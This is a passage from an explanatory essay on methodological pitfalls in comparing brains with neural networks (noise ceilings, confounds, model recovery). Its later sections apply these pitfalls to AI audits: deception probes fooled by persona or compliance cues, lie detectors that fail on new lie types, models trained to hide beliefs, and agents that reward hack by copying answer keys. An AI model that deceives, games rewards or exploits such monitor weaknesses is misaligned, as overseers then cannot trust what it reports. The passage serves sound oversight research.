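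The bias is often harmless, because Pearson and rank correlations don't change when every distance is too large by the same amount. It causes problems when some stimuli have fewer trials than others, or when the scanner measures some of them close together in time, so that they share noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no signal and a small noise correlation of 0.15 between neighbours in the sequence. They then compared two models. The first grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the second grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The comparison favoured the first model 76.8% of the time, only because that model grouped neighbours together. With cross-validated distances, the comparison favoured each model half the time.

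The noise normalisation, Σ in the formula, is a less dependable improvement. *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization* (Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues, 2021) tested it on three fMRI datasets and found that its effect on the reliability of RDMs varied a great deal. The paper advises caution before adding steps to the analysis. The case for multiplying separate runs doesn't depend on the normalisation.

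### New people and new pictures

A lab that compares two models usually wants the result to hold for new subjects and new stimuli, but many tests account only for new subjects. Schütt and colleagues measured the effect of this omission by simulating pairs of models that were equally good across 1,000 stimuli, then drawing a smaller set of stimuli for each experiment. A valid test would wrongly declare a winner at most 5% of the time. Tests that treated only the subjects as a sample did so more often as the number of subjects grew, reaching 60% with 40 subjects.

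More data made things worse because any small set of stimuli happens to suit one model slightly better. Adding subjects makes the estimate of that chance advantage more precise, until the advantage becomes statistically significant.

To include the stimuli, the researcher resamples them with replacement and recomputes the scores many times, leaving out the distance between a stimulus and its own copy (every model gets that one right). Resampling subjects alone gives a variance V₁, which contains the variation between subjects plus the noise. Resampling stimuli alone gives V₂, the variation between stimuli plus the noise. Resampling both gives V₁₂, which contains both kinds of variation and the noise three times over. The combination

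2(V₁ + V₂) − V₁₂

leaves each component in once. (The full method adds small corrections for sample size.) In the simulations it was accurate from about 20 subjects and 40 stimuli upwards.

Sometimes a study tests every condition of interest, so there are no others to generalise to. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of finger movements that tested all five fingers. When a study does need to generalise, it helps most to add more of whatever varies most. In their network-based simulations, the stimuli varied most, so new pictures improved the comparison more than new subjects did.

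### Misreading the ceiling

A model that reaches the ceiling has passed every test the data can provide, but those tests may not be strict. Schütt and colleagues say only that such a model cannot be statistically rejected, and Nili and colleagues recommend better measurements if the ceiling is far below 1. The reweighted deep network of 2014, for example, scored in the middle of a wide ceiling estimated from four people, so a considerably better model might have been indistinguishable from it. The claim that it fully explained the IT data was therefore too strong.

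Even a model known to be wrong can reach the noise ceiling. When Nili and colleagues simulated data from a known RDM, two crude category models reached the ceiling and scored significantly higher than the true model, because Spearman's correlation is biased towards such models.

A different mistake concerns units. Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting the repeated measurements into random halves, averaging each half and correlating the two averages. If that correlation is h, the Spearman–Brown formula

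R = 2h/(1 + h)

estimates the reliability of the full data. A perfect model explains a share R of the variance, so its correlation with the data is √R. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (2025) reviewed the literature and found that the most common reading takes R itself as the maximum correlation. With R = 0.49, a model that scores 0.42 then seems to reach 86% of the ceiling, when the right figure is 60%. *TRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts fMRI responses to films, got the ceiling right and slipped at the next step. It reached 0.54 of the maximum correlation, and the paper reads this as 54% of the explainable variance. Squaring gives roughly 30%.

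Dividing by the ceiling causes problems when the ceiling is low or badly estimated. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), some noisy voxels had scores above their own ceilings, so the researchers raised every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25 before dividing. This is sensible, but the results then depend partly on the minimum they chose. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), Maier, Gruaz and colleagues examined the usual estimators for encoding models and found that they underestimate the ceiling when people, or sessions with one person, express the same signal differently. Dividing by too low a ceiling inflates the model's score. They recommend instead reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. RSA avoids one of the biases they describe because it makes a single prediction for everybody.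 Another option is to plot the ceiling's lower bound next to the undivided scores, as *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) does.

Scores with different ceilings can't be compared directly. The model that scored 0.40 against the ten individuals would score 0.40/√0.37 = 0.66 against their mean RDM, because averaging removes noise. The ceiling would also rise, from 0.55 to 0.90. A score of 0.66 in one paper and 0.40 in another could therefore come from the same model and the same data.

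Models can have noise as well. A trained network gives the same response to the same picture every time, but training it again from another random starting point gives a somewhat different network. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, therefore propose a joint ceiling,

√(R_brain · R_model),

where R_model measures agreement between networks that differ only in their starting point. Whether to use it depends on the claim. For a claim about one particular network, the brain's reliability is enough. For a claim about an architecture or a way of training, the joint ceiling is the right one.

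### What still varies in an audit

A model's activations have almost no measurement noise, so measurements on a single input need almost no correction. But an auditor usually wants to claim that a model represents something across many situations, and the evidence for that claim varies with the prompts, the model's sampled outputs, the tool's training and the labels.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant context to exam questions and measured how much this changed a model's results on each question, using 20 trials with the context and 20 without. The split-half correlation of these changes averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 0.50 on the harder HLE, so part of each question's apparent sensitivity was chance. Different models were sensitive to different questions, with correlations near zero. The reliability on MMLU-Pro supports this negative result,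 because a true correlation of 0.30 would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

An auditor can measure this kind of variation by paraphrasing the prompts, though paraphrases of one scenario can't show how a reading would vary in other situations. The auditor can also measure sampling noise by asking for more outputs. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), a study of which problems a model learns to solve in reinforcement learning, found that with 64 samples per problem, sampling noise made up only 5 to 7% of the variance in a single training run's results.

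The tool is another source of variation. A probe is quick to train, so an auditor can train ten from different random starts and data samples and check whether they agree. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) did this with networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. It trained ten versions of each architecture, correlated the predictions of all 45 pairs, and combined the average correlation with the reliability of the human ratings into a joint ceiling like Chen and Bonner's. SAEs and NLAs take far more compute to train, and an outside auditor may receive only one finished copy, which isn't enough to measure this variation. An NLA also adds some variation of its own, because its verbaliser is a language model and may describe the same activation in several ways.

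Auditors usually can't retrain the model they are auditing. An audit of one deployed model doesn't require retraining because its conclusions are only about that model, just as the finger study's conclusions were only about the five fingers it tested. A claim that a certain training method produces deceptive models would require retraining, because it also covers other models trained that way.

Labels can be the noisiest part of the data. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, so even a perfect predictor would correlate with it at only √0.138 = 0.37. Pooling the ratings for each image raised the reliability to 0.525 and the highest possible correlation to about 0.73. People may agree more about whether a transcript is deceptive than about how safe a street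 looks, but an auditor can find out only by having several people label the same transcripts.

### A ceiling for a probe or an auditing agent

Suppose two people label transcripts as deceptive or honest, each is wrong with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

(1 − q)² + q².

If the two raters agree on 82% of transcripts, q is 0.1. A perfect probe would score 90% against either rater's labels, so a probe that scores 88% has little room to improve. Taking the majority of three such raters would raise the ceiling to about 97%. For graded labels, the equivalent ceiling is the square root of the labels' reliability, or the joint ceiling if the claim is about the probing method rather than one trained probe.

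The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the assumption that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters mistake polite evasion for honesty, they will agree more often, and the estimated ceiling will rise. A probe that has learned to overlook polite evasion will outscore one that detects deception correctly. Maier and colleagues describe the same failure in brain data, where noise correlated across trials inflates every estimator because it looks like signal.

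This ceiling also describes only the limits of the measurement. If a probe scores well below it, the probe may be too simple or the activations may lack the information. A network with random weights helps establish the floor, the score to expect when a network has learned nothing. When an analysis finds little or nothing, reliability should be the first thing to check. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) includes this check when studying attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. It measures each head's effect on two halves of the test data and correlates the halves across heads. If this reliability is below 0.3, it treats the effects as unresolvable and does not accept a small correlation as evidence that no relation exists. The cut-off is a convention, but a similar rule would suit audits that report no sign of a hidden goal.

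An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model and reports what it finds. On a model organism the right answer is known, so the main source of label noise is the grader, which may reject a correct answer in unfamiliar words. An auditor can estimate how often this happens by submitting correct answers in many phrasings. If the grader accepts 92% of them, even an agent that always finds the behaviour would score about 92%. The auditor can also give the agent prompts that are known to trigger the behaviour. If the agent then names the behaviour in only 80% of runs, better searching alone is unlikely to raise its score much above 80%. Neither figure shows whether access to the model's internals helped. To find that out, the auditor has to compare the agent with one that lacks access.

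The lesson about subjects and stimuli applies almost unchanged, with runs of the agent as the subjects and model organisms as the stimuli. Suppose two agents have the same average success rate across all possible organisms, but the difference between their success rates varies from organism to organism with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On a test with four organisms, the average difference has a standard error of 20/√4 = 10 points, however many times the auditor runs each agent. A thousand runs per organism would make a 10-point gap look conclusive, even though the agents are equally good. Adding a fifth or sixth organism would help more than adding runs to establish which agent is better.

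An auditor of a deployed model has no answer key, so they can't estimate a ceiling on accuracy. They can still repeat the audit and measure how often the conclusions agree. It is better to repeat it with a different tool and newly written scenarios, because audits that share both can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

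## Can two systems score as alike while using different features?

Two systems can get a high RSA score while using different features. Better measurements don't fix this problem, unlike noise, which lowers the score by an amount a lab can estimate. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, give the example of a picture set with balloons, light bulbs and dogs. Balloons and bulbs are glossy and rounded, while dogs are neither. A system that registers only gloss and one that registers only shape will both place balloons near bulbs and far from dogs, so their RDMs agree. Gloss and shape are second-order confounds in this set, because the distances between the stimuli follow the same pattern on both features. The resulting high score is called the mimic effect. In the modulation effect, the score between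 two unchanged systems rises or falls with the choice of stimuli.

### Two formulas, two datasets

The first of the paper's four studies uses two formulas in place of brains or networks. Each stimulus is a point in a plane, and each formula says how similar two points x and y are. One is a radial basis function,

κ₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which depends only on the Euclidean distance between the points (σ sets how quickly similarity falls off). The other is the cosine,

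κ₂(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. In dataset A, 50 birds and 50 bicycles cluster around the points (1, 8) and (8, 1). In dataset B, 50 dogs and 50 aeroplanes cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8). A few points picked by hand show the difference:

| Dataset | Pair of points | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, same cluster | (1, 8) and (2, 8) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
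| A, different clusters | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.90 | 0.25 |
| B, same cluster | (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| B, different clusters | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.90 | 1.00 |

In A, neighbours lie at nearly the same angle and distant points at different angles, so the two formulas produce highly correlated tables. In B, both clusters lie in the same direction from the origin, so their centres have a cosine similarity of 1, which is higher than that of two neighbours in the first cluster. The same two formulas now produce tables with a low correlation.

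### One pixel per category

Two formulas are very unlike a brain, so the second study uses image classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues trained a standard network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and computed its RDM for the categories. They then looked for ten positions in the image, one per category, whose distances from each other followed that RDM. A search program tried random positions, kept arrangements whose distances correlated above 0.70 with the RDM, and adjusted them until the correlation passed 0.90. The researchers added one pixel to every image at its category's position and trained a second network to classify the altered images.

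The second network learned to classify images using only the pixel. It classified images with the pixel perfectly but performed close to chance on images without it. The ordinary network did equally well on both. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks approached the noise ceiling and was comparable to the score between two ordinary networks.

Two control networks rule out the possibility that both networks compute the same features and differ only in the final step that turns features into a category. The controls learned from pixels whose positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the ordinary network's RDM. Like the first pixel network, they classified perfectly with the pixel and near chance without it, but their similarity scores were much lower. If leftover picture features had produced the match, the controls should have matched as well.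 With the pixels removed, all three pixel networks had low similarity scores.

### Monkey and human cortex

The third study compared networks with monkey IT cortex. The team took 3,200 pictures in eight categories that two monkeys had seen in an earlier experiment, and added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each, because the networks had trouble learning from a single pixel with so few pictures. The patch positions followed the monkeys' RDM. This time the networks started from random weights, so they had no features left over from earlier training on photographs. Without the patch, their accuracy was around chance. With the patch, they matched monkey IT as well as an ordinary network did, while the controls with uncorrelated or negatively correlated positions again scored significantly lower.

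The monkeys never saw the patches, so the match came entirely from the patches' positions. The experimenters could adjust 16 coordinates, two for each of the eight positions, and had to reproduce only 28 distances between the eight categories. A sceptic could fairly object that the confounds in real photographs, unlike these patches, are not arranged by a search program.

The fourth study addresses this by placing the pixels without using any brain data. It uses the 92 pictures from the 2008 comparison of monkeys and people, plus 818 others for training. The pictures fall into six categories that form a tree. Animate things divide into humans and animals, each of which divides into faces and bodies, and inanimate things divide into natural and artificial. In one arrangement, pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the image and those for animate things near the bottom, with humans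 on the left and animals on the right. Averaged over five such arrangements, the pixel networks correlated with human IT as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. When each category's pixel had a random position, the correlation was significantly lower.

A property can produce a good match just by following the category tree, and many ordinary properties probably follow it at least roughly. Cats and dogs resemble each other more than either resembles a ship, in shape, colour and texture. This fits the 2014 result in which an animacy classifier alone matched human IT as well as a whole network layer.

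Dujmović and colleagues don't claim that any published match rests on such a confound. To show that one does, someone would have to find the confound among the many properties of a photograph. A partial check is to test whether the match holds within a category, because a property that is constant within a category cannot make two systems agree about differences inside it. The match between monkeys and people disappeared among the 12 human faces, as it would if only the categories matched, but 12 pictures are too few to tell.

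### Why cross-validation does not catch it

Cross-validation fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. This exposes patterns that happen to occur only in the training part, but it doesn't expose a confound that is in both parts. The pixel networks classified new images perfectly as long as the pixel was there. Cross-validated distances, which researchers use to correct for noise, don't help either, because the pixel has the same effect in every run.

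Other statistical remedies require the researcher to know the confound. For example, a researcher must think of brightness and measure it before subtracting its contribution or balancing it across categories. With natural photographs and a deep network, the confound is usually unknown. Dujmović and colleagues also suggest combining RSA with other measures, such as CKA or encoding models. That seems less useful here, because every measure applied to the same pictures is vulnerable to the same confound.

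A set of stimuli can distinguish candidate features if those features vary independently across it. Suppose a set has two glossy round objects and two matt dog-shaped ones, and the distance between two objects is 0 if they share a feature and 1 if they don't. The RDMs for gloss and shape are then identical, with a correlation of 1. A better set would be a balloon, a ball of wool, a china dog and a live dog. The balloon has the same shape as the ball of wool but is glossy like the china dog. The two RDMs now correlate at −0.5 (with many objects of each kind, the correlation would be near 0), so a brain region's RDM can't match both well.

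A researcher who has rival models but no named features can use images on which the models make different predictions, which Golan and colleagues call controversial stimuli. Even a second set of ordinary pictures would help, because a large change in the score would be a warning. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam saw such a warning when they used unfamiliar objects and no network layer scored high.

### Is similar geometry all that anyone claimed?

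A defender of RSA can reply that the score is only meant to compare geometry, the pattern of distances. Some philosophers go further and hold that a representation consists of this pattern. On this view, two systems with the same pattern represent the world alike by definition. Churchland's view was close to this.

The reply is consistent, but it requires conceding that the pixel network represents photographs as the ordinary network does, even though the pixel network can't classify a photograph without its pixel. The geometry also depends on the stimuli, so the two networks share it only for a given set of pictures, and the match disappears when the pixels are removed.

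The reply also doesn't fit the way researchers have worded their results. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar geometry, but they quote some who went further. Kriegeskorte wrote that deep networks learn representations "highly similar to representations in human and nonhuman primate IT cortex", while granting that the networks are not biologically detailed. Cichy and colleagues made a causal claim, concluding that hierarchies in the brain's visual pathways emerge "as the result of task constraints of object categorization". Their control showed that the match between network layers and brain stages depended on what the network had learned. This shows what a network needs to match the brain, but the brain's own hierarchy could have another origin.

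In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) used RSA to compare 23 language models with fMRI recordings, and presented the scores as a measure of how effectively the models "simulate cognitive language processing". The scores are correlations between tables of distances, so they can't establish that the models simulate that processing.

Similar RDMs are still useful evidence for some purposes, even though they don't show that two systems use the same features. For example, a researcher can hypothesize that a brain region responds to brightness, compute the RDM this predicts, and compare it with the RDM from recordings of that region. If the two match, some other property might still have produced the brain's RDM, but the researcher at least knows which property the predicted RDM is based on.

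### Language models and people reading

The best-known comparison of language models with brains had much the same problem, though it did not use RSA. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues fitted linear encoding models to predict three sets of brain recordings from the activations of 43 language models. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, accounted for all the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, and the researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even untrained models did surprisingly well, which suggested that their architecture was somewhat brain-like.

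In the most studied of the three sets, people read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner recorded one response per sentence. The 2021 analysis assigned sentences to the training and test data at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training data. Brain responses that are close in time resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the text. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, therefore built a baseline that contains no language and assigns similar numbers to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. This baseline predicted the brain responses better than GPT2-XL did.

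They also calculated how much of the language model's success the baseline could account for:

Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_baseline) / R²_model,

where R² is the share of the variance in held-out responses that a regression predicts. If the baseline reaches 0.10 alone, the language model 0.08 alone, and the two together 0.11, then the model adds 0.01 to the baseline. That is an eighth of what the model predicts alone, so Ω is 87.5%. In the actual data, Ω was 81.5% in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

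Holding out whole passages solves this problem, and the baseline's score drops to zero. GPT2-XL still has some predictive power, but its middle layers, which had been the worst, are now the best. So cross-validation can catch leakage between training and test data if the researcher splits the data properly, but it can't catch a property that occurs in every passage. Two such properties, sentence length and position in the passage, remained.

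Sentence length and position fully explained the success of untrained GPT2-XL at predicting brain activity. Even before training, the network adds a code for each word's position to its input. Its summed activations also reflect sentence length, because one of its operations gives every word's activations a positive average, which makes the sum larger for longer sentences. Once a regression included length and position, adding the untrained network did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

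Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to trained models and all three sets of recordings, with whole passages, sentences or stories held out. Their simple features were position and word rate, plus, for the passages, fixed word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. These features accounted for over 85% of what trained GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 80% in a set of single sentences and nearly 100% in a set of spoken stories. Results for three other language models were similar. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted words better no longer predicted brain activity better.

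A high Ω shows that the recordings can't separate two explanations, but not that the simpler one is true. Hadidi and colleagues note that in the single-sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. Word position might therefore predict brain activity only because it is correlated with meaning. Testing this would require different stimuli, such as lists of unrelated words, which have positions but no sentence meaning. Hadidi and colleagues also limit their conclusions to these three datasets. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one shuffled the data, and studies with longer, more natural stories often find that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better.

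Other researchers have tested the match in ways that partly answer the criticism. Doerig and colleagues compared language models with visual cortex and found that a model's vector for a picture's whole caption matched the brain better than the average of vectors for its separate words, so the words alone don't explain the match. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations with fMRI data survive a change of similarity measure and occur only for models trained on human language. This is evidence against the idea that position fully explains the correlations, since a model trained on other sequences would presumably encode position too.

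In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well, and the models got worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving syntax and meaning. The paper concludes that a model needs alignment with the brain to be competent at language. It seems safer to conclude only that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information a model needs for language, which could be true of two systems that work quite differently. Vision researchers could check their networks against a known order of brain areas. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that language has no such reference, so there is no agreed way to tell a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

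### What a deception probe may be tracking

An auditor's probe is more easily confounded than an RSA score. To confound an RSA score, a property has to reproduce a whole pattern of distances, whereas any property that tends to accompany the label can mislead a probe. For instance, if the deceptive examples in the training data all involve role-play, the probe may learn to detect role-play instead of deception.

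Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes for the language model Llama 3.3 70B on responses that look deceptive but aren't meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the sarcastic remarks, the answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and the lies an actor recites in a rehearsal, but fewer than 36% of the responses in which the model translated or paraphrased a character's lie. Translating a lie doesn't change its topic, so topic alone can't explain the false alarms.

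In another test, the model answered as a medieval peasant with the beliefs of the time. A probe trained on role-play scenarios flagged 96% of these answers, and one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest flagged 4%. Both probes judged the same answers, so the gap must come from how the researchers built the probes, most likely from the training examples.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well such probes performed, while the choice of facts in the training data explained 2.5%. The paper concludes that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content. But probes that detected whether the model was following a certain kind of instruction would give the same result. The finding makes factual content an unlikely confound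 but provides little evidence about the others.

### A test that separates the candidates

Auditors can use the same remedy as vision researchers. In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues published test sets that separate truth from several properties that normally accompany it (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*). They had three language models answer simple factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once in a persona such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as a normal assistant, even if the persona would believe it. This definition is debatable, but they argue that the user receives the same falsehood either way.

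They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing, and a score near 0 means that the probe gets the order consistently backwards. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer had come with a persona prompt and every true answer with the standard prompt, so a probe could have reached 1 just by detecting the persona. The researchers then placed both answers under the same persona prompt. They also built three further sets:

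- **Likelihood:** examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt gives a character a false private belief, without asking the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** only the wrong answer follows an instruction about format. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training data:

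| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
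| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements plus questions that demand a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compliance column is the most informative. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would score 0.5, while a score of 0.03 means that the probe rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful 97% of the time. Truthfulness and obedience had presumably occurred together in its training data. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 in this column, and the exception had ranked the persona answers backwards.

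The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They designed its training data to remove these confounds, so, as they say, its perfect scores on the three special sets are not very surprising. The persona results are better evidence because they didn't train the probe on the persona data.

Each question has both a true and a false answer, so a probe can't infer the label from the question's topic or difficulty. Both answers also have the same persona prompt, so it can't use the prompt either. However, the false answers are in the persona's voice and the true ones are in the assistant's, so a probe could still get some information from tone. There may also be other, unidentified confounds. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special sets but scored 0.17 when both answers had the same persona prompt.

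### Reward hacking

Topic and difficulty are harder to separate from the label when the target is reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies a task's scoring rule without doing the intended task, for example by copying the answer key. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a direction in activation space that accompanies this behaviour. The researchers found the direction by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. They report that probes for it generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning misses.

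To show that the signal is more than a spurious correlation, Goodfire looked at which internet texts activate it most. One describes computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that hid information it would need later. These examples make it unlikely that the signal reflects something irrelevant, such as the length of the code. But both texts only describe cheating, so they don't show whether the signal tracks cheating itself or the topic of cheating. Testing the signal on an agent that honestly reviews someone else's rigged test would separate the two.

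Task difficulty needs the same attention because, as Goodfire notes, impossible tasks encourage cheating. A probe that detected only that a task was going badly would therefore flag many of the runs that involve cheating. Testing it on hard tasks that the agent solved or failed honestly would reveal the problem, but such runs can be scarce. Across three open models and three benchmarks, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, so a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time. In their checklist, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to match positive and negative examples on topic, length, tone and style, and to vary difficulty.

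### New kinds of lies

If a detector has learned a confound, it should fail when the lies change and the confound no longer accompanies them. The benchmark Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on different types of lie, and it found that they fail to generalise from one type to another. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked whether better training data would fix this. One suspicion was that earlier detectors had learned from lies that someone else had written for the model. So they collected about 200,000 labelled examples from models that had produced the lies themselves, in 12 settings. They then fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family to say whether a transcript contained a lie. (These detectors are whole language models, not probes.)

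AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie that had been in the training data. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Training on a wider mix of lies didn't help. Detectors trained on one kind of feigned inability did well on another, in which the model deliberately played bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted these transfers better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

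About a quarter of the labels changed when another language model checked them, but random labeling errors can't explain the gap, because they would have lowered the score on familiar lies too.

How well a detector works also depends on how the lie came about. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared models prompted to lie with models trained to hide something. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. Three detectors that rely on activations or output probabilities reached 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. For one family of hidden behaviours, the researchers also prompted a model to behave as the trained models did. Their "Did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted version and failed on the trained one, so the training itself must have caused the failure.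 A monitor that read the models' written reasoning still reached 0.82, but it had the advantage that the researchers had trained these models to state the hidden belief in that reasoning.

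## Does the measure pick out the right model when the right model is known?

Researchers can check a lie detector because they know which answers in their test set are lies. Nobody knows which model of the brain is right, but a neuroscientist can test a similarity measure on a known network instead. In a model recovery test, the researcher records the activity of one of several candidate networks, treats the recording as if it came from a brain, and uses the measure to score every candidate against it. If the network that produced the data ranks first, the measure has recovered it. The recovery rate is the share of trials in which this happens, and guessing among N candidates would give 1/N.

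A measure that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a real brain, where the true model isn't even among the candidates. (Auditors have an equivalent in model organisms, which they train to have a known hidden behaviour.)

### Six networks and no noise

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, made the test as easy as they could. The candidates were six image classifiers with very different designs. Three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image. The others were a recurrent network with feedback connections (CORnet-S), a vision transformer, which uses attention to combine information from distant parts of the image, and a "mixer", which uses neither convolution nor attention. Most of the target networks had the same architecture as one of the candidates but came from a different training run, while the mixer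 target was an exact copy of the mixer candidate. All the networks saw the same 3,200 pictures, and there was no measurement noise.

The linear encoding model ranked the right architecture first for most layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture predicted the target better. For example, a researcher given ResNet18's activations could have concluded that they came from CORnet-S, and therefore that the system had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks.

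CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, although some others scored nearly as high. Han and colleagues sampled only 3,000 units per layer, to imitate the limited reach of electrodes. When they used all the units, the right architecture's lead over the others grew.

The pictures mattered too. To measure how well a test separates the right architecture from the others, Han and colleagues used the index

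(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the score of the right architecture and b is the average score of the wrong ones. The index was lower for images of texture and noise than for objects or photographs, even in early layers. Brain-Score used texture and noise images for its comparisons with early visual areas. That set had only 135 images, against 3,000 or more in the others, which may explain some of the difference.

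A more realistic version of the test left the target's own architecture out of the candidates. The aim was only to tell whether the target used convolution or attention. The test compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, two convolutional networks and a transformer. With CKA, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly for one layer of the first convolutional target, seven layers of the second and seven of the transformer. With regression, the numbers were three, six and one. Scores within each group varied so much that a researcher who tried only a few networks of each kind could easily pick the wrong group.

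They also found that AlexNet, the convolutional network from 2012, predicted monkey neurons about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If a network with exactly the right architecture would score no higher than that, a higher score on a brain benchmark can hardly be evidence of a better architecture.

### Layers and brain areas, with noise

Schütt and colleagues obtained better results with RSA under more realistic conditions. They simulated fMRI recordings from one layer of AlexNet, averaging neighbouring units into voxels and adding realistic noise. They then used all the layers as candidates. A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in 1.5% of cases. The rate was 0.3% when the simulated people and the pictures both varied and the test allowed for both.

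These error rates count only simulations in which a wrong layer won significantly. A simulation with no significant winner doesn't count as an error, so the rate of recovering the right layer may be well below 98.5%.

They also used real recordings, with brain areas as the models. From scans of five people who had viewed 50 pictures, they computed an average RDM for each cortical area. They then drew smaller, noisier datasets from one area and checked which area's RDM matched best. Data from five people were enough to tell the areas apart with about 30 pictures and 16 scanning runs. In mice, they could reliably distinguish six visual areas by their RDMs when they used all the data.

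These successes are consistent with Han and colleagues' findings. Different brain areas, or early and late layers of one network, differ much more in what they do than rival networks trained on the same photographs do. Most disputes about models of the brain are about such rival networks.

### Twenty models and millions of judgments

Many comparisons adjust each network to the data before scoring it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how this affects recovery. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million judgments in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. They multiplied the features from each network's last representational layer by a matrix W, which can reweight and mix the features freely. With 1,024 features, W has over a million entries.

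The similarity S of two pictures is the dot product of their transformed features. The network's prediction for pictures a, b and c is then

P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)],

so a is likely to be the odd one out if b and c are similar. T sets how random the answers are. The researchers tuned it so that simulated answers varied as much as people's do (one person's answer matches the majority of the others 67.8% of the time).

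Each simulation used one fitted network to generate answers to new questions in place of people. It then returned to the original features of all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, fitted a new W for each network to part of the simulated answers, and used each to predict answers about pictures left out of the fitting. With 30 random samples for each of the 20 networks, there were 600 simulations for each amount of data.

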